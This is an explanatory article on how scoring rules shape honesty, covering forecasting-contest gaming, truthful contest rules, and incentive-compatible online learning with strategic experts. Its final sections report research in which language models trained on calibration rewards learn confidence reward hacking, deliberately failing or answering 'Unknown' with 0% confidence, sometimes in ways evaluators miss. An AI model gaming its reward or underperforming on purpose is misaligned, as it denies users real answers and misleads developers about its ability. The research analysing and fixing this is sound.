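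The M6 case is evidence that a capable contestant will sacrifice average performance for rank when the leaderboard shows how to do it, though not that anyone did so with probabilities. The mechanism still applies directly to probability forecasts, because having investments correlated with rivals' corresponds to agreeing with their forecasts.

Monroe and colleagues suggest limiting what the leaderboard reveals, because contestants are most likely to misreport when they know they are far ahead or far behind. This would have removed the information Staněk used, but it wouldn't have stopped Landgraf, who had no leaderboard to watch and simulated one.

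### When forecasters can see each other

On many platforms, forecasters can see each other's forecasts, or at least the average. In the example with one question left, a leader who sees the follower switch to 60% can copy the forecast and secure the lead. The follower therefore does best to wait until just before the deadline. Both have a reason to delay, so the organizer gets the information late.

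Copying also helps forecasters who aren't leading. Suppose a platform scores forecasters by how much they beat the average score of everyone else, and two others have forecast 40% and 80%. A newcomer who knows nothing about the question can copy their average, 60%. If the event happens, the newcomer's penalty is 0.16 and the others' average penalty is 0.20. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.40. The newcomer gains 0.04 either way. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, in general, copying the average forecast never scores worse than the others do on average, and scores better whenever they disagree.

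Someone who copies the average may well be truthful, because it can be the best available guess for a person without other information. But copying harms the average by making it count the same opinions twice. It also makes the average respond more slowly to news, because people who copy on many questions seldom come back to update. Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that in 2021 a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median on every question. At least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast.

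Public forecasts and comments also give away knowledge, which helps competitors when only relative performance counts. Sempere and Lawsen found that the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. They think the rates would be higher without the competition, but they had no comparison group without such incentives. One of the ten provided more direct evidence, reporting that they commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". The organizers of a tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize eventually required at least three comments from each participant.

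Forecasters can also benefit from spreading false information. A forecaster can open extra accounts and use them to make bad forecasts, which improves the main account's relative score. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider misleading comments an urgent problem in 2021, but they point to PredictIt, a political betting market where fake polls had moved prices. After one fake poll showed the musician Kid Rock ahead in a US Senate race, the price of a bet on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The people who made up the poll may have wanted attention more than money.

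### Scoring rules on forecasting platforms in 2021

Some distortions came from the platforms' scoring formulas and would have existed without any prize. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open let people update their forecasts daily and averaged their daily Brier penalties over the days until the question resolved. When a question resolved early, the few daily forecasts made before then determined the whole score.

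Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a treaty within a year, and the only opportunity is a summit in two weeks. A forecaster puts the chance at 10%. If the countries sign, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the whole score. If they don't, the forecaster says 0% for the remaining 50 weeks, and the first two weeks hardly count.

| Forecast before the summit | Penalty if they sign | Penalty if they don't | Expected penalty | Expected penalty with fixed weights |
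|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (truthful) | 0.81 | 0.0004 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74% | 0.07 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The forecast with the highest expected score before the summit is 74%. Sempere and Lawsen show that the distortion has practically no limit. If an event can only happen on the first day of a two-year question, a forecaster who believes it has a 1% chance maximizes their expected score by reporting about 88%, and this figure approaches 100% as the question gets longer. Hoga and Lehmann studied an early-resolution effect on Metaculus that pushes forecasts in the same direction, but it depends on forecasters being impatient, whereas this distortion follows from the arithmetic of the score.

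As a possible example, Sempere and Lawsen show the forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, which they think started out too high. They don't believe the forecasters did this on purpose. People may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts improved them, or those who happened to make such forecasts may have risen in the rankings. One question isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from ordinary overestimation.

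Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length fixes this, because every day then has the same weight no matter when the question resolves. With this change, the truthful forecast comes out clearly ahead, as the last column of the table shows. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw since the original government-funded tournament, where the other participants voted against fixing it. It also said that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. Metaculus already weighted its scores correctly in 2021, but new users complained so often about getting few points for questions that resolved early that the site added an explanation to its help page.

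## Contest rules that keep forecasts truthful

Contestants in a winner-take-all contest care only about finishing first, so correcting the scoring formula isn't enough to make their forecasts truthful. An organizer could pay everyone by score instead, but Witkowski and colleagues note that a single large prize attracts more attention and requires fewer payments. They looked for a rule that keeps the single prize and still makes truthful forecasting each contestant's best strategy.

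A contest rule that makes the truthful forecast strictly better than any other has to involve chance. Without randomness, a forecaster either wins or doesn't once its rivals' forecasts and the outcomes are fixed. It can choose among infinitely many forecasts, so many of them must lead to the same result, and the truthful one can't always be strictly better than the rest.

### A lottery for each event

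Their 2018 rule, ELF (short for "event lotteries" and "forecaster"), gives each forecast a score of one minus its Brier penalty. After each event, a lottery awards one point to one of the *n* forecasters. A forecaster's chance of getting the point is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

The forecaster with the most points at the end wins the prize, and a random draw breaks ties. (The later journal article calls this rule I-ELF and uses the name ELF for a different rule, described below as the single lottery.)

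Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 90%, 70% and 40%:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Chance of the point | Score if it doesn't | Chance of the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 40.5% | 0.19 | 17.2% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 36.5% | 0.51 | 33.2% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 23.0% | 0.84 | 49.7% |

If the middle forecaster believes the probability is 70% and reports that, it expects a 35.5% chance of getting the point. Reporting 100% would lower that chance to 32.5%. Under the highest-score rule, reporting 100% would instead raise its chance of winning from zero to 70%.

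A forecaster whose report differs from their belief by *d* lowers their expected score by *d*². Under ELF, this lowers their chance of winning the point by *d*²/*n*, and their rivals share the lost chance equally. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also produce valid probabilities, but the divisor would depend on the outcome, so the truthful forecast would no longer be best.

### From points to the prize

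Let *V* be the forecaster's chance of winning the contest if it gets this point, minus its average chance if a rival gets it. Reporting a probability that differs from its belief by *d* reduces its chance of winning by *V* × *d*²/*n*. Getting a point can't lower a forecaster's chance of winning, so *V* is never negative and lying never helps. As in the lottery for a single forecaster, the forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't matter.

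This argument requires the forecaster to believe that the events are independent of one another, and that its rivals' performance on them is too. Otherwise the value of a point can depend on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an election upset a 50% chance. If the upset happens, a rival who expected it will probably win most of the later points too, so a point is worth a third as much to the forecaster as it would be without the upset. By the odds formula for such rewards, the best report is 25%.

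For dependent events, Witkowski and colleagues average each forecaster's chances of winning over all the events and hold a single lottery, which is equivalent to picking one event at random and awarding the whole prize on it. This keeps forecasts truthful however the events are connected, but no forecaster's chance of winning exceeds 2/*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters. With 100 forecasters, even a perfect one wins at most 2% of the time, and one whose average score is 0.05 above that of the others wins 1.05% of the time.

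### Showing the standings

When events are independent, the organizer can publish outcomes, forecasts and Brier scores during the contest. Witkowski and colleagues require only that the organizer wait to draw the lotteries until everyone has made their last forecast.

The condition matters because published points can make a forecast irrelevant. Suppose the organizer draws each lottery immediately, and the totals before the tenth and last event are 5, 3 and 1. Nobody can catch the leader, so *V* is zero for all three forecasters. They have no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth or study the question. If the organizer hasn't drawn the first nine lotteries yet, the last point could still decide the contest.

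Before that stage, a truthful forecast is still best even when totals are public, as long as other participants' later forecasts don't depend on the standings. A visible point total therefore weakens the incentive to be honest but doesn't create an incentive to misreport.

### The price in luck

The lotteries add a lot of noise. Suppose 100 events each have a 50% chance, and one forecaster always reports 50% while a rival is off by 20 percentage points each time. If both are honest, the better forecaster has the higher total score 97.7% of the time. Under ELF, the better forecaster gets each point with probability 52% and wins the contest only 65.5% of the time. Raising that to 97.7% would take 2,500 events.

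The best forecaster is less likely to win when there are more contestants. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) considers one perfect forecaster among rivals who are always completely wrong. With 100 contestants, the perfect forecaster has a 2% chance of getting each point, and each rival has a chance of just under 1%. After 100 events, the luckiest of the 99 rivals usually has more points than the perfect forecaster, who wins only about 8% of the time.

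Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one event and two forecasters, no truthful rule can favour the more accurate forecaster more than ELF does. The proof covers rules that treat both forecasters alike, change smoothly with their forecasts and always give the more accurate one the better chance of winning.

### Accepting small lies

Frongillo and colleagues asked whether a rule that tolerates slight misreporting could find good forecasters with fewer events. Their rule, known in machine learning as *multiplicative weights*, draws one winner at the end. Each forecaster's chance is proportional to

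e<sup>η × total score</sup>,

where η is a small number that the organizer chooses. One event changes the exponent by at most η, so the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score on that event. For any η below 1/4, a report more than 4η away from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. With η = 0.0025, no sensible forecaster lies by more than one percentage point.

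A forecaster is near-best if its average squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ε. The table shows how many independent events are enough to pick a near-best forecaster with 95% probability when ε is 0.1. In the formulas, δ is the permitted chance of failure, here 0.05, and the multiplicative-weights row uses η = ε/40.

| Rule | Events that are enough | 100 forecasters | 442 forecasters |
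|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, original bound | 2(*n* − 1)²/ε² × ln(4(*n* − 1)/δ) | 17.6 million | 407 million |
| ELF, improved bound | 5(*n* − 1)/ε² × ln(4(*n* − 1)/δ) | 444,000 | 2.3 million |
| Multiplicative weights | 200/ε² × ln(2*n*/δ) | 166,000 | 196,000 |
| Highest score, if everyone is honest | 2/ε² × ln(*n*/δ) | 1,520 | 1,820 |

Frongillo and colleagues also prove that every rule needs on the order of log(*n*)/ε² events, even a rule with access to the forecasters' true beliefs. Multiplicative weights therefore matches the non-strategic benchmark up to a constant factor. They conclude that, up to this constant, strategic behaviour does not increase the number of events needed. But the constant is about 100, which would matter a great deal to an organizer.

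For ELF, the number of events has to grow at least as fast as *n* log *n*, and the same is true of a broader class of truthful rules that award one point per event. It is not known whether some other exactly truthful rule can reach the benchmark.

The last column uses the size of Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, which Frongillo and colleagues describe as equivalent to 2,278 binary events. That is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, but only 63 games counted towards the score. The standard of ε = 0.1 is also loose, since a forecaster who is off by 30 percentage points on every event meets it even if the best forecaster is perfect. A standard of 0.01 would multiply every figure in the table by 100.

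These are worst-case guarantees, so a real contest may need fewer events. The guarantee for multiplicative weights requires fewer events than ELF's only when there are about 38 or more forecasters. In the example with two forecasters and 100 coin flips, the better forecaster typically leads by 4 points, which gives it a 50.25% chance of the prize at η = 0.0025. Reaching 95% would take about 29,000 events, compared with 1,700 under ELF. A larger η would favour the leader more but would also permit larger lies.

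Dependent events can make the task impossible. Witkowski and colleagues point out that if every later event copies the first, a thousand events contain no more information than one. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) analyses how many events a contest needs when outcomes are correlated.

### Weighting experts by their record

Someone who uses experts' forecasts continually can adjust each expert's weight after every event. The usual aim is low *regret*, which means the user's total penalty is not much higher than that of the best single expert. An algorithm has "no regret" if the average difference per event goes to zero. The classical guarantees take the experts' reports as given, but an expert who wants influence may change its reports to gain weight.

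*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses the election site FiveThirtyEight as its motivating example, because the site rated pollsters publicly and gave better-rated ones more weight. A standard algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × penalty after every event. If the penalty is the linear score, experts again do best by rounding their beliefs to 0% or 100%. In the paper's example, one expert believes 49% and another 100%, so together they favour the event, but the first expert reports 0% and the algorithm ends up with a tie.

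They prove that under this penalty no natural algorithm has vanishing regret relative to what the experts believe. Their best truthful algorithm has an expected total penalty of up to 2.62 times that of the best expert, whereas with honest experts the ratio can approach 1. The Brier penalty avoids the problem because a truthful report then maximizes an expert's expected new weight.

This solution works only if experts care about their absolute weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. An expert's share depends on how much weight the others lose, which depends on the outcome.

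Suppose ten experts start with equal weights and nine of them say 0%. The tenth believes 50%. If the event happens, the other nine lose a lot of weight, so whatever weight the tenth keeps is a larger share of the total. The tenth expert therefore reports more than 50%. With η at 0.5, its best report under the standard update is 62%.

Freeman and colleagues found a remedy in *wagering mechanisms*, in which people bet on the quality of their forecasts and divide the stakes according to their scores. In their algorithm, each expert bets a fraction η of its share on every event:

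new share = old share × (1 − η × (own penalty − weighted average penalty)).

The shares always add up to one without any division, and each expert's new share is linear in its own penalty. The truthful forecast is therefore best for the next share:

| Report of an expert who believes 50% | Expected share, standard update | Expected share, wagering update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.57% | 11.13% |
| 62% | 12.66% | 11.06% |

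The regret after *T* events with *K* experts is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*), which has the best possible order for penalties in general. Betting the whole share would not work, because one bad forecast could leave a good expert with almost nothing.

They tested the algorithm on the public's forecasts from FiveThirtyEight's American football contest. Over a season of 267 games, it performed almost identically to the standard update. A third algorithm, Hedge, did better than both. All the algorithms used the same recorded forecasts, so the test compares their performance when reports don't change and can't show whether the new update makes anyone more honest. Hedge multiplies weights by e<sup>−η × penalty</sup>. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) notes that Hedge isn't truthful even for experts who care about absolute weight.

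The wagering update also works for choosing several experts at once. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) shows that treating every possible group as a single expert preserves truthfulness. However, choosing 5 experts out of 50 this way requires tracking 2.1 million groups.

### Experts who look further ahead

Under the wagering update, an expert who cares only about its next share does best by reporting truthfully. An expert who cares about a later share can gain by misreporting, because a good forecast adds most to a share close to one half. Two evenly matched experts may therefore want to avoid large swings in early rounds.

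In Freeman and colleagues' counterexample, an expert assigns a probability of 70% in the first round and expects to do much better than its rival in the second. With η at 0.5, its best first report is 69.4%, which raises its expected final share by about four millionths compared with reporting 70%. Freeman and colleagues left open whether larger gains are possible.

They also proposed repeating a slightly modified ELF before every event and following the expert who wins. This rule keeps far-sighted experts truthful, but they couldn't prove that it has no regret. The modification is necessary because, with two experts who report only 0% and 100%, the original ELF always follows the one with the better record so far, and an unlucky sequence of outcomes can make that expert wrong repeatedly.

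Frongillo and colleagues gave the first no-regret result for far-sighted experts, using multiplicative weights with a small learning rate η. With *n* experts and *T* events, the regret measured against the experts' beliefs is at most 2√(10*T* ln *n*), as long as no expert uses a strategy that is worse than another whatever the rivals do. For 10 experts and 10,000 events, this bound is 0.096 per event, and no report differs from the expert's belief by more than about two percentage points.

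Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, introduced an exactly truthful algorithm that reverses ELF's lottery. For each past event, the algorithm picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its penalty on that event. It then follows the expert with the fewest penalty points.

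Before each new event, the algorithm discards all the penalty points and draws them again. The proof of truthfulness depends on this redraw, which prevents experts from learning from past draws that their next forecast won't matter. The proof also assumes that experts regard the events as independent.

Redrawing the points can change the leader before any event, which makes the regret hard to analyse. Komiyama and colleagues therefore bound the regret of a version that keeps its old draws. In this version, the leader can lose its place only in a round when the algorithm picks it, so the leader changes far less often. When experts are truthful, both versions follow each expert with the same probability on any given event, so they have the same expected regret.

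With *N* experts, the regret is of order √(*TN*) × log *T*, compared with √(*T* log *N*) when experts are honest. For 100 experts, that is almost five times as much, before counting the log *T* factor. The regret is higher because the algorithm uses only one expert's penalty per event. Giving all the experts independent chances of a penalty point would use more information, but Komiyama and colleagues show that the algorithm would no longer be truthful. For example, an expert who believes 50% and knows that its only rival will say 100% would report less than 50%. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that every exactly truthful algorithm has regret of at least order √(*TN*).

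If the user sees only the forecast of the expert it follows, the proven regret is larger, of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup> for a fixed number of experts. Freeman and colleagues proved this rate for short-sighted experts, and Komiyama and colleagues matched it up to a logarithmic factor for far-sighted ones.

### Why contests still use the highest score

No large forecasting platform appears to use any of these rules to choose winners. In 2024, Monroe and colleagues still described picking the highest total score as the most popular method. Witkowski and colleagues note that a standard spreadsheet can run ELF even for a very large contest, so computation isn't the obstacle.

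A more serious objection is that luck has too much influence on who wins. Companies use Kaggle to find people to hire, and a rule that usually passes over the best entrant serves them badly. Contests with dozens or hundreds of questions are far too short for the guarantees to apply. Many questions also depend on each other, such as those about several races in one election, and the single lottery used for dependent questions gives the best forecaster little advantage.

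The incentive for honesty is also weak. With two equally good forecasters and 100 events, misreporting one forecast by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of winning under ELF by 0.04 percentage points. The students in Danz and colleagues' experiment often gave up a whole percentage point of their chance of winning. Under multiplicative weights, forecasters may still spend time looking for small gains instead of improving their forecasts. Frongillo and colleagues suggest a smaller η to discourage this, but the contest would then need even more events.

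The lotteries require a score with a lower and an upper limit, which excludes the logarithmic score that Metaculus and Kaggle's basketball contest have used. They also reward extra accounts. If 100 people of similar skill enter once each and one more enters ten times with the same forecasts, the person with ten entries wins the single lottery about 9% of the time instead of 1%. An organizer would have to verify identities to prevent this, whereas under the highest-score rule ten identical entries are no better than one.

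## Language models rewarded for the confidence they state

A language model can learn to game a score it has never seen, unlike forecasters in a contest, who know the rules and adjust their forecasts to them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. If a useless kind of answer scores well, training makes it more common, whether or not the prompt mentions a score.

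Developers have begun to train models this way on their *verbalized confidence*, the probability of being right that a model states with its answer. An experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to game its score without being told about it. The researchers started with a model that correctly answered 63% of the questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several short texts. They trained it further with the Brier score of its stated confidence as the only reward. The prompts asked for an answer, an analysis of uncertainty and a confidence level, and didn't mention any reward. The model's accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

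In this kind of training, each answer gets its own reward and the model sees no earlier questions or grades, so it can't offset past errors. If a developer instead rewarded low ECE across a whole batch of answers, the model could do well by stating its average accuracy every time, like the forecaster who gave 55% for a thousand different events. An agent that sees its grades as it works is a separate case because it can use them to adjust its next answer.

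### How failing on purpose can pay

A language model that forecasts its own success also produces the answer, so unlike a weather forecaster, it can make the outcome certain by answering wrongly. If it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0%, its forecast is truthful and perfectly calibrated, and it incurs no Brier penalty. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it makes the truthful forecast best only when the forecaster can't change the event's probability.

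The obvious remedy is to reward right answers as well. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus *k* times the squared error of the stated confidence. Let *c* be the chance that the model's best answer is right. If the model gives that answer and truthfully states *c*, its expected squared error is *c*(1 − *c*), so its expected reward is

*c* − *kc*(1 − *c*).

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 always earns exactly 0. With *c* at 30%, the honest attempt earns 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 if *k* is 1, but 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12 if *k* is 2. The second reward therefore favours failing on purpose. The table also shows the Brier score on its own and a reward that uses the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score:

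| Chance of success | Brier score only | Right answer + Brier, *k* = 1 | Right answer + Brier, *k* = 2 | Right answer + log score | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*. The model learns to give a wrong answer, or none, and state a low confidence, because that earns a higher reward than an honest attempt. For any *k* above 1, this happens when the chance of success is below 1 − 1/*k*, which is 50% for *k* = 2 and 75% for *k* = 4. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. The damage is greatest on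 hard questions, because an honest attempt earns more on easy ones.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues trained models with *k* equal to 1 and called the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". They proved that this reward has two properties:

- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right.
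- Among answers with truthful confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The first property holds because the reward for a right answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the Brier score alone determines which confidence is best to state. The second holds because the expected reward is *c* − *c*(1 − *c*) = *c*², which rises with *c*.

They also found which other scores would work. Suppose the chance of success rises by one percentage point. The model then gets the reward for a right answer one percentage point more often, and the reward for a wrong answer that much less often. Being better at the task therefore pays as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every level of stated confidence. If *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) are the penalties for stating *p* with a right and a wrong answer, and λ is the bonus for being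 right, the condition is

*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p*.

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2*p*, which has a maximum of 1 at a confidence of zero, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. With *k* = 2, a right answer stated at 0% would earn −1 and a wrong one would earn 0. For the logarithmic score, the left side is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough.

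The theorem describes the best strategy under the reward, which training may not find, but RLCR came close in practice. The table shows the results on HotpotQA for a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that the stated confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers.

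| Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Same with the log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Brier score only, applied to the confidence and analysis | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Brier score only, applied to everything | 0% | 0 | – |

The fourth row shows another way to close the loophole. The optimizer adjusted only the text after the answer, so it couldn't improve the reward by making the answer worse. Accuracy stayed at 62%, but the AUROC was 0.53, which means the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The forecaster who says 50% every day in alternating weather has a similar problem.

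*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trains the confidence after the model has given its answer. It averages the Brier penalty over every possible number from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. On HotpotQA, this lowered ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for one model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for another, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a third.

On six other sets of questions that RLCR hadn't trained on, its average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model that Damani and colleagues had rewarded only for right answers. But results from a single set can be misleading. The second model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, because it stated between 85% and 100% confidence on everything and got about 90% of those questions right.

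The log score's loophole had no visible effect on HotpotQA, so Damani and colleagues built a task to expose it. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. Under RLCR with the Brier score, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. Under the log version, it answered −1 nearly every time, so its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all zero. With the log score, an honest attempt gets a higher reward than answering −1 only if its chance of success is above 65%, and 34% is well below that.

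### Which rewards are safe in general

RLCR pays the same bonus for every right answer. Tan and colleagues allow any pair of rewards, *f*(*p*) for a right answer stated with confidence *p* and *g*(*p*) for a wrong one. They call a pair *non-hackable* if truthful confidence is best and a greater chance of success never lowers the expected reward. For smooth rewards, they prove that this requires exactly three conditions:

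- *f*′(*p*)/(*p* − 1) = *g*′(*p*)/*p* at every confidence *p*. This makes the slope of the expected reward zero when the stated confidence is truthful.
- The common value of these two ratios is never positive. Higher confidence then never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition is the one that rules out hacking, and it only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence. As confidence increases, the reward for a right answer, *f*, never falls, and the reward for a wrong answer, *g*, never rises. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it does so at every confidence level.

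The same check shows how to repair the log score. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight from 1 to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. They also had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the scoring program converted to a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The lowest possible probability was 1/202, at which a right answer still earns slightly more than a wrong one.

### The link to penalties for wrong answers

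A different proposal asks the model to decide whether to answer, without stating a number. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues point out that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing. Tan and colleagues describe the Kalai group's alternative as giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold.

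With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of success, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At a 60% chance, the expected score is −0.6, so the model should abstain. Answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of success is above *t*.

This rule reveals only which side of the threshold the model's confidence is on. To get a number, imagine that the model sits many such quizzes with different thresholds and answers in those where *t* is below its stated confidence. If *w*(*t*) is the weight of each threshold, the total rewards are

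*f*(*p*) = ∫₀<sup>*p*</sup> *w*(*t*) d*t* and *g*(*p*) = −∫₀<sup>*p*</sup> *w*(*t*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*.

A model that understates its confidence skips quizzes it should have answered, and one that overstates its confidence answers quizzes it should have skipped. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of this form is non-hackable. They also prove that every non-hackable reward has this form, apart from constants added to *f* and *g*, where the constant added to *f* is at least as large as the one added to *g*.

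RLCR is one of these mixtures. Setting *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*) in the formulas gives *f*(*p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)² and *g*(*p*) = −*p*², which are RLCR's rewards. Training with RLCR is therefore equivalent, on average, to training with an abstention threshold drawn at random for each question, with low thresholds more common than high ones.

### Confidence reward hacking in training

Tan and colleagues trained three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and compared hackable with non-hackable rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA. They trained Qwen 3 on two of these four datasets and Gemma 4 on one.

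The modified version of HotpotQA makes it possible to see which questions a model gives up on. Tan and colleagues removed two source texts from every question. For the easy questions they removed two irrelevant texts, for the medium ones a relevant and an irrelevant text, and for the hard ones both relevant texts. On hard questions, the model had to rely on what it already knew. These are the results for Qwen 2.5:

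| Reward in training | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| RLCR (*k* = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Log score, reduced weight | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Brier with *k* = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Log score, full weight | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
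| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

The bottom three rewards are hackable. With *k* = 2, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than the model in the top row. The full log score, which has the higher threshold, reduced right answers more at every level. By the end of training, Qwen 2.5 sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

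The ranking is almost reversed if the models are judged by ECE or the Brier score. The model that never gives a right answer has the best figures in both columns. Failing on purpose improves a record in the same way as choosing easy questions, so the lost accuracy doesn't show in the Brier score and an evaluator has to look at accuracy as well. Accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average RLCR reward, is 0.21 for the RLCR model, 0.17 for *k* = 2 and 0.05 for the full log score.

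Comparing a model before and after training may not reveal the problem either. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 got 27.9% of the modified HotpotQA questions right, with an ECE of 0.53. After training with *k* = 2, it got 28.6% right, with an ECE of 0.04. The same amount of training with RLCR brought accuracy to 41.7%, but a developer who saw only the first two results would conclude that training had fixed the calibration without lowering accuracy. Tan and colleagues warn that selective hacking can go unnoticed because overall accuracy may rise while the model deliberately fails some questions.

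A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. On DeepMath-103K, both *k* = 2 and the full log score drove accuracy to nearly zero, whereas rewarding only right answers gave 42%. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, the same two rewards lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less. In the hardest third of BigMath, the chance of success averages about 32%, so *k* = 2 should make giving up attractive on many questions, but the model still answered 32% of the questions in that third correctly.

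Tan and colleagues leave the reasons for these differences to future work, and Damani and colleagues suspect that both the questions and the size of the model matter. The differences may arise partly because an optimizer can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. A model without its source texts will sometimes say it doesn't know, while a model solving an ordinary mathematics problem may hardly ever do so.

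A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid of the Brier and log scores that meets all their conditions. A model trained with it reached 26% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, compared with 41% under RLCR. The hybrid gives the model less reason to attempt hard questions. At a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.05 under the hybrid and 0.09 under RLCR. The hybrid also penalizes confident mistakes much more. The model began training with 16% accuracy and an average stated confidence of about 93%, at which a wrong answer earns −1.7 under the hybrid and −0.9 under RLCR.

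The theorem compares giving up with an honest attempt whose stated confidence is truthful, but a new model is usually overconfident. At the start of training on DeepMath-103K, the average RLCR reward was −0.56, so answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 would have immediately improved the reward. The model could gain more by learning to state its confidence truthfully, and under RLCR it did, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will take that route.

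### When is giving up acceptable?

Some developers may want a model to decline questions that it would probably get wrong. The reward with *k* = 2 favors answering only if the model's chance of success is above 50%, and "Unknown, 0%" doesn't mislead anyone. But the developer may have chosen *k* only to give calibration more weight, without realizing that it also sets a threshold for abstaining.

A model that stops attempting hard questions also stops learning from them. Damani and colleagues tested a reward that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told the model never to abstain, it got 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions right, the same as RLCR, but its ECE was 0.31, because it had learned when to answer without learning how to state a confidence. They add that such rewards can discourage a model from exploring difficult questions and are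 better suited to teaching abstention than to raising accuracy.

When both relevant texts are missing from a modified HotpotQA question, "not enough information" arguably describes the situation correctly, but the scoring program marks it wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should give that answer with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near zero.

### Miscalibration that isn't gaming

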